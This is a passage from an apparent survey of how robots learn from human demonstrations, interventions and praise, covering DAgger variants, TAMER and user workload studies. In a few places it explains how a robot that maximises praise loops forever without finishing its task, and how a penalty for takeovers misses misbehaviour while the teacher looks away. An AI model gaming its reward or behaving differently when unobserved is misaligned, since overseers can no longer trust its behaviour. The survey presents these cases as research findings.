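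Maximum-entropy methods deal with the zero reward by assuming that the teacher is somewhat unreliable. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrations on chosen features, such as distance travelled or tea spilled, they pick the one that is otherwise as random as possible. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ with return $G(\tau)$ is then

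$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta G(\tau')}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably the teacher picks the option with the higher return. A teacher with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a high $\beta$ almost always picks the best option. In the tea example, going round has a return of 8 and the other route has a return of 4. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ goes round 98% of the time, and a teacher with $\beta = 0.1$ does so 60% of the time.

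Under this model, a teacher with a reward of zero everywhere would choose between the routes at random. The chance of ten detours in a row would be about 0.1%, compared with 83% for the original rewards and $\beta = 1$, so the data count strongly against the zero reward. But the demonstrations don't fix the scale, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ gives exactly the same probabilities. Even with $\beta$ fixed at 1, we can't tell how much worse the other route is if the teacher never takes it. A gap of 40 between the routes fits ten detours slightly better than a gap of 4.

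Bayesian methods start with a prior probability for each possible reward function and multiply it by the probability of the demonstrations under that function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contrasts the resulting distribution over reward functions with the single reward function that the maximum-entropy method returns. A robot that still considers both $f = 10$ and $f = 100$ plausible can ask for help when they imply different routes. However, the designer chooses the prior, and when the demonstrations can't distinguish two reward functions, their relative probability depends only on that choice.

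All these methods need a model of how the teacher's wishes lead to actions, and the usual models are crude. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list several ways in which people differ from them. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but behavioural research contradicts both assumptions. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which a wrong model of the teacher led to large errors in the inferred reward. Such errors matter a great deal if the purpose is to find out what the teacher wants, but less if the reward is only a means of copying the teacher.

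A single $\beta$ also implies that the teacher attends equally to everything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who demonstrates how to carry coffee across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about it. A standard method would treat the variation as indifference. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality parameter, but when that parameter is near zero, the demonstrations contain no information about how much the feature matters. The robot then has to ask the person or use another signal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) suggests that combining different kinds of data may remove some of the ambiguity.

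### Learning values from the teacher's results

To learn a value function from demonstrations, the machine also needs the rewards, which may come from the environment or from a reward function it has already learned. It can then add up the rewards from each state to the end of the recording and fit $V$ to the totals by minimising

$$\sum_t \big(V(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

For the long route, this gives the values worked out earlier, such as 8 at the start. These are the values of the teacher's policy, which may not be the best one. If the teacher crosses the rug half the time, the average return from the start is 6, but a robot that always goes around it would get 8.

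The recordings contain no data on actions the teacher never took. A teacher who always goes round provides data for Q(start, hall) but none for Q(start, rug). A neural network will still output a number for the rug, based on what it has learned about other states and actions. If that number is 12, a robot that picks the highest Q value will drive over the rug. Choosing the maximum makes this worse, since it favours actions whose values the network has overestimated. Learned reward functions have a similar weakness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes penalising reward functions that make actions look optimal when no demonstrator tried them.

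A less consistent teacher can therefore be more useful here. A teacher who sometimes crosses the rug is a worse example for cloning, but provides data on both actions, so the machine can learn that the hall is worth 8 and the rug 4.

The machine can also fill the gaps by trying actions itself. Advantage-weighted actor-critic learns initial Q values from demonstrations and corrects them using the machine's own attempts. It then imitates the recorded actions, giving each a weight of $e^{A/\lambda}$, where $A$ is the estimated advantage and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method favours better actions. With $\lambda = 4$, a robot that normally goes round would give the move into the hall a weight of 1 and the move over the rug a weight of 0.37.

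### Skill and interfaces

A demonstrator has to be able to do the task in a way the machine can reproduce. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*, asked four people to insert a pipette into a vial with a hand-held copy of a robot's gripper. With such a device, people can easily make movements that the robot can't follow. In one condition, a coloured plot after each attempt showed which parts of the movement the robot could follow. Policies cloned from the demonstrations succeeded 85% of the time on average with this feedback and 47% without it. Participants also rated their own performance much better with it. Their average rating of mental demand was 5.5 with feedback and 4.4 without, on a scale that ended at 9.5, but with only four people this difference was not statistically significant.

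The controls can matter even more. In *DexDirect*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of demonstrating with a robot arm and a many-jointed hand. With DexDirect, the teacher moves the arm directly by a handle, while a webcam tracks the fingers of the teacher's other hand and the robot's fingers copy them. The other two systems use teleoperation, in which the arm follows the teacher's movements from a distance. TeleDex tracks a smartphone that the teacher moves, and AnyTeleop tracks the teacher's arm with a camera. Ten people new to all three systems used each one for five tasks, including unplugging a USB connector and wiping a whiteboard.

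| Measure | DexDirect | TeleDex |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations in the same time | 481 | 151 |
| Overall workload (adapted NASA-TLX) | 2.01 | 3.08 |
| Mental demand | 1.77 | 3.19 |
| Effort | 2.17 | 3.40 |
| Frustration | 1.47 | 2.79 |
| Physical demand | 3.23 | 2.72 |

AnyTeleop did worst, with 28 successes and an overall workload of 3.81. Both differences in overall workload were statistically significant. DexDirect spares teachers the mental work of translating their own movements into the robot's, but adds the physical work of pushing the arm around. It may therefore suit a light arm and two-minute sessions better than a heavy arm and a full day. The teacher must also stand next to the robot and use both hands to control a single arm.

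The comparison has some weaknesses. Kim and colleagues compared their own system, DexDirect, with a version of AnyTeleop whose arm control they had rebuilt, and participants had only a minute to practise each task. Participants who kept failing may have reported frustration with their results as much as with the controls. The study also doesn't show which of DexDirect's features helped, because direct guidance both removed the tracking delay and let teachers feel contact with objects.

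Helping teachers decide what to demonstrate has had less effect on the workload they report. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) had 26 people use a joystick to teach a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle. For half of them, the robot requested demonstrations starting near the goal and then progressively further away. For the others, it requested demonstrations wherever it was most uncertain. The gradual sequence cut the median teaching time by about 60% and the median number of failed attempts from 11 to 5, but none of the six NASA-TLX workload items differed significantly between the groups. Many participants complained about the awkward joystick, which Hou and colleagues suspect masked any difference.

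Merker and colleagues found something similar when people guided a real arm by hand, so a poor joystick cannot be the whole explanation. Their 12 participants had to keep a mug upright and close to the table while avoiding a laptop and a person. In one condition, the robot named the goal it was unsure about before asking for more demonstrations. Participants then concentrated on that goal and let their movements vary more on the others. But they reported an average workload of 25.6, not significantly lower than the 28.1 reported without this guidance. They still had to move the same arm along a similar path, and each demonstration took about as long.

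### Are demonstrations hard in themselves?

Much of the mental load of demonstrating a movement seems to come from the interface. Participants in the *DexDirect* study did the same tasks with the same robot under all three systems, and mental demand was 45% lower with DexDirect than with TeleDex. In cognitive load theory, most of that difference is extraneous load. This explanation also fits the lunar-lander experiment by Koppol and colleagues, in which people flew with four keys and found demonstrating one of the easiest forms of teaching.

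The demonstrator still has to satisfy every requirement at once. Someone moving the arm has to manage the cup and the laptop together, while someone comparing two videos can look at the cup first and then the laptop. None of these interface studies included a second signal, such as ratings or preferences, so they don't show whether a well-designed demonstration is easier to give than a judgement on the same robot.

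Teachers usually give demonstrations to language models by typing, which most of them already do well, so their effort goes mainly into working out what to write. A person who can't solve a mathematics problem can't demonstrate a solution, though they may still be able to check one.

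## Interventions and corrections

Cloned policies go wrong mostly in states that the demonstrations don't cover. The obvious remedy is to ask the teacher what to do in the states the machine reaches by itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a way to do this in 2010, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). It works in rounds:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the machine clones a first policy.
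2. The machine acts on its policy, mistakes included, and records the states it reaches.
3. The teacher goes through those states and labels each with the action they would have taken.
4. The machine adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, retrains on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

With $\pi^*$ for the teacher's policy and $\pi_k$ for the machine's policy in round $k$, the data set grows like this:

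$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{(s, \pi^*(s)) : s \text{ visited by } \pi_k\}$$

If the tea robot drifts onto the rug in the first round, the teacher labels those states "reverse", so the next policy has examples to copy when it is on the rug.

This slows the growth of errors because of the $uT\epsilon$ bound from the previous section, in which $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. To derive the bound, let the machine control the first few of the $T$ steps and let the teacher finish. Moving the handover one step later gives the machine one more action, which is wrong with probability $\epsilon_t$. Moving it from the start of the task to the end, one step at a time, gives

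$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\,\epsilon_t = uT\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average error rate in the states the machine itself reaches. DAgger trains on those states, so it lowers $\epsilon$ directly. For a given error rate, doubling the length of the task then doubles the bound, whereas it quadruples cloning's $T^2\epsilon$.

The growth is linear only if mistakes are repairable. If the robot tips the cup over in the hall, the teacher can't put the tea back, and $u$ can be as large as $T$.

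### Labelling without control

A teacher who labels for DAgger has to predict what an action would have done, while a demonstrator sees the result of each movement and adjusts the next one.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had 10 students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then added 40 more to train one policy. To train a second policy, they instead labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts in two rounds of DAgger. To label an attempt, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and the DAgger policies about 40%.

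Five of the students also tried to reproduce the controls from their own demonstrations using the labelling interface. Their labels had a correlation with the original controls of 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. The students had driven through these states themselves, so unfamiliar situations can't explain the mismatch. The robot's mistakes may have added another difficulty, because they led to states that required reversing or sharp turns, which are harder to learn than the direct route.

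In 100 random grid worlds with perfect labels from a computer, DAgger beat cloning when the policy was a simple linear rule, but the two were equally good when the policy was flexible enough to represent the teacher's. This fits the finding by Foster and colleagues that cloning's penalty shrinks for such policies.

Laskey and colleagues also proved that DAgger can keep choosing the wrong policy however many labels it collects. For example, a robot makes three left-or-right choices but can learn only one direction for all of them. The best route is left, left, left. Choosing left at the start carries a 1 in 4 chance of slipping to the right, where the correct remaining choices are right and right. If this happens during the only demonstration, the robot records one left and two rights, so it learns to go right. On every later attempt it goes right, and the teacher again labels the choices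 left, right, right, so it never learns to go left. More demonstrations would fix this, because most of them stay on the left.

### Letting the teacher take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, in *HG-DAgger*, give the teacher real control. In this human-gated version of DAgger, the machine acts until the teacher sees it entering an unsafe state. The teacher then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. With $g(s) = 1$ while the teacher is in control and 0 otherwise, the action comes from

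$$g(s)\,\pi_H(s) + (1 - g(s))\,\pi_N(s)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human's policy and $\pi_N$ the novice machine's. The machine copies only the actions recorded while $g(s) = 1$.

Some versions of DAgger also execute the teacher's actions, but only at random steps. Kelly and colleagues argue that this switching feels like a lag in the controls and makes people steer differently. For instance, pilots who share control with an automatic system may overcorrect. Letting the teacher take over without interruption avoids this problem.

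The task in the HG-DAgger experiments was to weave a car between stationary vehicles, both in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavioral cloning all started from a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned more from the same number of labels than the other two, and its driving was more like a person's. In the last round it collected fewer labels because the human expert seldom had to intervene.

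The drawback is that the teacher has to watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the method is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly.

### Letting the robot ask for help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot request help, so the teacher can do something else in the meantime. The robot asks when a state is unfamiliar or risky. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains five networks on different samples of the teacher's data and checks how much their chosen actions differ. For risk, it uses a Q function that estimates the discounted chance of reaching the goal:

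$$\text{risk}(s, a) = 1 - Q(s, a)$$

The risk estimate is high at moments that are familiar but delicate, such as lowering a ring over a peg. The user sets a budget, say 1% of steps, and the software sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of past states exceeded. Once the teacher takes over, they keep control until the robot's intended action is close to theirs and the risk is below its usual level. This stricter rule for returning control prevents rapid switching.

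Ten people supervised three simulated robots that had to pick up rings and thread them over pegs. They used HG-DAgger and three methods in which the robot asks for help. SafeDAgger asks when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the teacher's, and LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for handing back control. Participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help, except with HG-DAgger, where they only watched and intervened.

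| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Rings placed by the robots | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Seconds steering | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Total seconds | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

Afterwards, participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more mentally demanding and frustrating than the other two. They struggled to keep track of three robots at once with HG-DAgger and disliked the constant interruptions with SafeDAgger. Automatic requests for help therefore don't necessarily make supervision easier, and overly frequent requests can be about as tiresome as none at all.

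ThriftyDAgger also trained a better policy than HG-DAgger when one person taught one robot, with 73 successes in 100 tests compared with 57. Better timing may not be the only reason, because the teacher steered for 42% of the 10,000 training steps with ThriftyDAgger and 17% with HG-DAgger, which gave the robot far more human actions to copy. In a block-stacking task, the teacher again steered for longer with ThriftyDAgger, but the policy did slightly worse, with 52 successes compared with 56.

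### What one intervention can teach

Suppose the tea robot turns towards the rug, and the teacher grabs the controls and steers it into the hall. The teacher's steering can train a policy, the timing of the takeover indicates that the robot's prospects had become poor, and the interruption can serve as a penalty.

HG-DAgger minimises the cloning loss, $-\log \pi(a_H \mid s)$, over the teacher's actions $a_H$ and ignores everything the robot did alone. To a lesser extent, it also uses information about when the teacher takes over. It records how much an ensemble of networks disagrees at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these figures to get a threshold for judging where the finished policy is unsafe.

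Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use the timing to train the policy as well. They assume that people take over when their own action would be much better than what they expect from the robot:

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\; \Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\Big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is what the teacher expects the robot to do, $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The teacher's own policy $\pi_H$ favours actions with high Q values.

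In the tea example, the hall route has a Q value of 8 and the rug route has 4. With $c = 3$, a teacher who is sure that the robot will take the rug intervenes about 83% of the time. If the teacher thinks the two routes are equally likely, the expected value of leaving the robot alone rises to 6, and the probability of intervening falls to 16%. It is also 16% if the teacher is sure about the rug but stiff controls raise $c$ to 5. So when a teacher does not intervene, the robot may have been doing well, the teacher may have misjudged it, or intervening may have been too much trouble.

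MILE trains on the timing and the replacement action together:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{timing}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{action}}$$

The timing loss is the negative log probability of the teacher's choice at each step to take over or leave the robot alone. The action loss is the same as in HG-DAgger. MILE doesn't need to fit a value function, because it assumes that the teacher chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The difference between two actions' Q values then equals the difference between their log probabilities, so MILE can use the log probabilities instead and train the policy directly.

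Korkmaz and Bıyık asked 10 people to supervise a real robot arm fitting a block through a hole. Their formula predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. In a separate test with one operator, their method, MILE, reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while methods that only imitate made little progress.

Reinforcement learning can use the stop without copying the teacher's action at all. Korkmaz and Bıyık describe a method called RLIF that gives a negative reward when the teacher intervenes and zero otherwise. With a penalty of 1,

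$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the teacher takes over at step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The machine then learns to avoid whatever leads to a takeover. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action two steps before a takeover has a return of −0.81, if no other takeover follows. The teacher can drive clumsily, since the machine only needs a record that a takeover happened. However, a robot that misbehaves while the teacher is looking away receives no penalty. The penalty also gives the machine little information per step. In the simulations for *MILE*, RLIF was unreliable, possibly because it had too few attempts to learn from.

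### When people step in, and how well they do

MILE and RLIF both depend on why people take over, and until recently researchers mostly tested such methods on simulated teachers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people familiar with remote control as they supervised a simulated robot learning three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs contained about 2,000 trajectories. To judge each action, the researchers separately trained a strong policy for each task and used its value function as the reference.

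The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What differed was recent progress, since the value of the robot's state had levelled off or dropped over the preceding steps. The researchers therefore propose a simple rule based on the change in value over the last $k$ steps:

$$\Delta_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k})$$

People take over with a fixed probability when $\Delta_t$ is below a threshold, and with a lower probability otherwise. A tea robot turning in circles in the hall would trigger this rule. V(hall) stays at 9 and each turn loses only 1 unit of reward, so no single move looks terrible, but after several turns a teacher would lose patience.

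On new data, the progress rule predicted 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened, compared with 11.4% for the other rule, so much of people's timing remains unexplained. The protocol may also have influenced the result, because participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

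If stalled progress is the main trigger, a takeover shows that something went wrong over a period, and a method that attributes the problem to the latest action will often pick the wrong one. The timing of the takeover suits a value function better, though it gives only a rough comparison between two moments, not a number such as V = 9.

The replacement actions were also worse than many methods assume. The person's action had a higher reference value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. After a typical correction, the reference policy would have needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after its own best action. For ordinary demonstrations, the ratio was 1.9. In 30% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from the goal than before.

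These figures may understate how well people did. A participant who grasped an object from the left would score badly if the reference policy had learned to grasp it from the right, even though both grasps work. Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of such differences in style between people's corrections and the robot's final policies.

Their method, Q-OIL, uses a takeover as a hint about where to explore. It adds a bonus $b$ to the reward for the teacher's actions. RLIF penalises takeovers, but the two ideas are compatible, because the penalty is for the robot's behaviour before the takeover and the bonus is for the teacher's behaviour during it. The danger is that the bonus leaks backwards. If heading for the rug reliably brings in the teacher, and the teacher's moves earn a bonus, an ordinary Q function will learn that heading for the rug is a good idea. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping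 two Q functions and fitting the optimistic one to

$$r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

where $Q_{\text{task}}$ learns only from the task's own rewards, so the bonus applies to the teacher's action and goes no further back. As takeovers become rarer, so do the bonuses. The policy also imitates the teacher's actions, but only with a small weight.

Four people then trained simulated robots with six methods on two tasks. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates. HG-DAgger made some progress but copied too many poor corrections, and RLIF did not learn within the time allowed. In simulations with a perfect teacher, HG-DAgger was competitive again. Copying the replacement action therefore suits a skilled teacher, while a less skilled teacher may help more by showing the machine where to explore.

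### The load of watching

Steering a robot out of trouble takes skill and effort, so researchers have tried to share that work too. In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the robot continues to act during a takeover, and the software combines its action with the person's:

$$a = (1 - \alpha)\,a_H + \alpha\,a_R$$

The robot's share $\alpha$ shrinks when the two actions point in different directions, when the robot is in unfamiliar territory, or when the person pushes hard.

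Fourteen novices used both BlenDAgger and HG-DAgger to help a real robot arm either put a can in a cupboard or scoop almonds into a bag. With BlenDAgger they finished faster and spent fewer steps intervening. Smith and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is a difference with how likely they are if there is none. The factors were 13 for time and 20 for intervention steps, both well above the threshold of 3. The factor for overall NASA-TLX workload was 0.54, which is inconclusive. The study therefore detected no reduction in workload from the shorter interventions, but it is too small to rule one out.

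The quality of the data also depended on who provided it. When two of the researchers intervened, the almond-scooping policy reached 50% success with BlenDAgger and 15% with HG-DAgger. The novices' data improved the policies less, and with HG-DAgger it reduced full success on that task to zero.

The workload result may have been inconclusive because people had to watch the robot just as closely under both methods. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on watching. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while also checking its labels for objects it found. When the robot got stuck, they could place a waypoint for it to follow. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot gave no alerts. In another, it gave an alert whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or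 had explored nothing new for 10. In the third, a policy trained on simulated missions decided when to ask for help, based on whether the robot was likely to recover alone and whether help was likely to work.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
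| Alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |

Workload was significantly lower with learned alerts than in either of the other sessions. Participants said the alerts saved them from constantly checking the robot while they worked on the labels. The robot did not learn from their waypoints, so the experiment measured the workload of supervising rather than teaching. However, a teacher using HG-DAgger has to watch the robot in much the same way.

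Counting only the seconds of control therefore understates the work. In the three-robot study by Hoque and colleagues, people using HG-DAgger steered for 533 seconds but had to pay attention for the whole 793-second session. With ThriftyDAgger, they could play the card game between requests.

The formula that Hoque and colleagues use for the burden on the teacher has the same gap:

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

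$C$ is the number of takeovers, $L$ the time lost in switching, and $I$ the average number of actions per takeover. The formula omits the effort of watching. If switching takes no time, it gives HG-DAgger a much lower total than ThriftyDAgger in the single-robot training described earlier, with 1,705 steps of steering compared with 4,153. But the HG-DAgger teacher also watched the other 8,295 steps. HG-DAgger would demand more effort overall if watching a step took more than about 30% as much effort as steering one, but nobody has measured that percentage.

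Time pressure is another easily overlooked demand on the teacher. The ring-threading simulation paused during a takeover until the person pressed a key, so participants had time to think about each move, unlike a driver who has to take the wheel of a moving car. The overall workload scores for the real robots include an item on time pressure, but neither Smith and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report it separately, so how much a hurried takeover adds to the teacher's workload remains unknown.

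### Saying which way to change

A teacher can correct a machine without taking over or working out the exact action. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses relative corrections such as "more to the left". The teacher indicates which way to change the action to raise its Q value, but not by how much.

From these answers, a network $\phi$ learns to predict the correction for any state and action. The machine then applies it repeatedly to its own proposed action until the changes become very small:

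$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k)$$

The network can replace the teacher in new situations, so a few hundred answers can guide many thousands of practice steps. The machine still learns from the task's own reward, and the corrections help it find that reward sooner.

Schiavi and colleagues compared signals using simulated teachers. A walking robot that had to reach a goal without collisions needed only 50 to 100 demonstrated actions, compared with 350 to 500 relative corrections or almost ten times that many good-or-bad labels. In a billiards game, relative corrections were at least as useful as the same number of demonstrated actions, while good-or-bad labels took five times as many. Relative corrections work best for small adjustments. They did not help when the researchers moved the walking robot to a very different building, where it had to change direction sharply.

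For a test on a real robot, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. They chose between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise", and gave 500 answers in under 40 minutes, or less than five seconds each. They did not have to specify exact movements, which had made labelling difficult for Laskey's students. But the robot only had to choose a direction on flat ground, and an arm with seven joints would need more complicated questions. The researchers also knew the system well and did not measure mental load, so it is unclear how easy a newcomer would find the task.

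## Ratings, praise and value judgements

Someone who can't say how a robot should change its action may still be able to say whether the action was good. Pressing a "good" or "bad" button takes a fraction of a second and requires no skill at operating the robot. It is harder to decide what the resulting number should change in the robot.

### Four rules for one score

Suppose the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$, arrives in state $s'$ and receives a score $h$ from the teacher. If the score is a reward, the machine should add it to the scores that follow. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of Q for each action. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the new score plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

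$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[h + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the teacher has already taken the long-run consequences into account, there is nothing to add from later states. The machine only needs an estimate $\hat H$ of the score itself:

$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\big[h - \hat H(s,a)\big]$$

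If the score is an advantage, it can change the policy directly. With $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the policy,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, h\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the action more likely. A positive score moves the policy in that direction, and a negative score moves it in the opposite direction.

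The score may also be just a "right" or "wrong" label, which is sometimes mistaken. The machine then counts the labels for each action and calculates how likely that action is to be right.

The rules for reward and for long-run value differ only in the term that contains $\gamma$. They are identical when $\gamma$ is 0, so choosing between them means choosing how far ahead the machine should add up praise.

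### Adding up praise

Discounting doesn't necessarily stop the tea robot from pacing in and out of the hall for praise. Suppose the teacher gives +1 for each correct move and nothing for stepping back from the hall to the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, delivering the tea by the long route earns

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 = 2.71$$

Walking back and forth between the start and the hall earns +1 on every other move, for ever:

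$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} = 5.26$$

A robot that maximises praise will therefore never deliver the tea. If the teacher gives −1 for every step back, circling is worth only 0.53, but the teacher then has to notice every one of those steps.

A lower discount factor also removes the problem, because circling is worth more than delivery only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.75. At 0.7, circling is worth 1.96 and delivery is worth 2.19.

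Circling also earns more reward than delivering because delivery ends both the task and the praise. If the robot instead went straight back to the start for another cup, every move on the delivery route would earn +1 indefinitely, for a total of $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, nearly twice what circling earns.

Knox and Stone tested how often real teachers create such loops in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). They first examined data from 46 people who had trained machines to play Tetris or to drive an underpowered car up a hill. All but one had given more reward than punishment, and the exception had given equal amounts. Eight of the machines trained on Tetris couldn't clear ten lines a game, but their teachers had still given more reward than punishment.

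In the main experiment, people trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, using one key for reward and another for punishment. A program learned to predict the score for each move and planned the route with the highest total, using one of five discount factors between 0 and 1. Among the 42 people whose data the researchers kept, training succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. In 35 of the 42 learned reward functions, at least one loop had a positive total, so a robot with a discount factor of 1 would have circled forever. Even among the people who punished more than they rewarded, half created such a loop.

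Some teachers adapted their feedback. Most of those training agents with a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward, and one person in the 0.9 group complained that only the punishment key had any effect.

A separate test used reward functions learned from 19 of the people who had trained the car. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 led to the worst possible driving, yet the machine collected more predicted praise than at $\gamma = 0$. The bad driving therefore came from the objective itself rather than from a failure to optimize it.

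Knox and Stone then repeated the maze experiment with 107 people, but moved the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water, so there was always more praise to earn. Success rates were now similar for every discount factor below 1. They also tested the successfully trained robots in two new situations. Of the 19 trained at $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 reached the water every time from squares off the usual route, and 9 reached it when an obstacle blocked the route. None of the robots trained at a discount factor below 0.9 reached the water when the route was blocked.

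The robots that looked further ahead had learned something about the goal, while a robot with $\gamma = 0$ had learned only which move its teacher liked in each square. Treating praise as reward can therefore let a machine find another route when its surroundings change, which is the usual benefit of learning a reward function.

However, the maze was so small that the program could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move, which isn't possible in larger tasks. When the researchers used a planner that mostly updated squares near the robot, success fell sharply even when the task had no end. Unvisited squares kept their initial value of zero, so praise made familiar places look better than the unexplored route to the water. For practical applications at the time, Knox and Stone recommended that machines maximise only the immediate score.

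Earlier successes with praise as reward may have depended on low discount factors. In one, a prosthetic arm learned with $\gamma = 0.99$, but Knox and Stone point out that each step lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted 13% as much as an immediate one.

### TAMER and the immediate score

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had already proposed a method that ignores future scores. They called it TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Their argument is that an attentive teacher has considered where an action leads before pressing the button, so the machine doesn't need to work this out again. TAMER fits $\hat H$ to the scores and chooses

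$$a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

which means the action with the highest predicted score.

TAMER does not update its predictions when the teacher is silent, since the teacher may be satisfied or may have looked away. Punishing a bad action lowers its predicted score until another action has a higher one, and the machine then tries that action. TAMER has no separate procedure for trying new actions.

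The predictions don't have to be accurate as long as they put the actions in the right order. A teacher could score the hall 8 and the rug 4, or +1 and −1, and the robot would go into the hall either way. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues interpret the score as the Q value of the action under the policy the teacher has in mind. This makes it a value judgement that assumes the robot will behave well from then on.

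Nine people used TAMER to train programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines on average. The best program in the comparison that learned without a teacher cleared about 5 by then. But after thousands of games, methods that adjusted the policy directly cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the human-trained programs ever did.

TAMER can also unlearn a behaviour because of praise. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still when it saw a ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, which added up to a large score, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

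The single press gave a lower score than $\hat H$ had predicted, so the estimate for staying fell below the estimate for driving. Suppose the tea robot's estimates are 5 for going into the hall and 2 for waiting, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Three single presses for going into the hall would lower that estimate to 3, then 2, then 1.5. It would then be below the estimate for waiting, so the robot would start to wait.

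### Why the same step can earn praise or blame

TAMER works as intended only if an action deserves the same score whatever the machine usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption in their experiment with the virtual dog. People recruited online trained it to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

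After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. For two rounds it behaved as the participant had been led to expect, and in the third it always took the alright dog's detour, so every participant judged the same first step at the same point in the session.

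| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The scores after bad behaviour were significantly higher than in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

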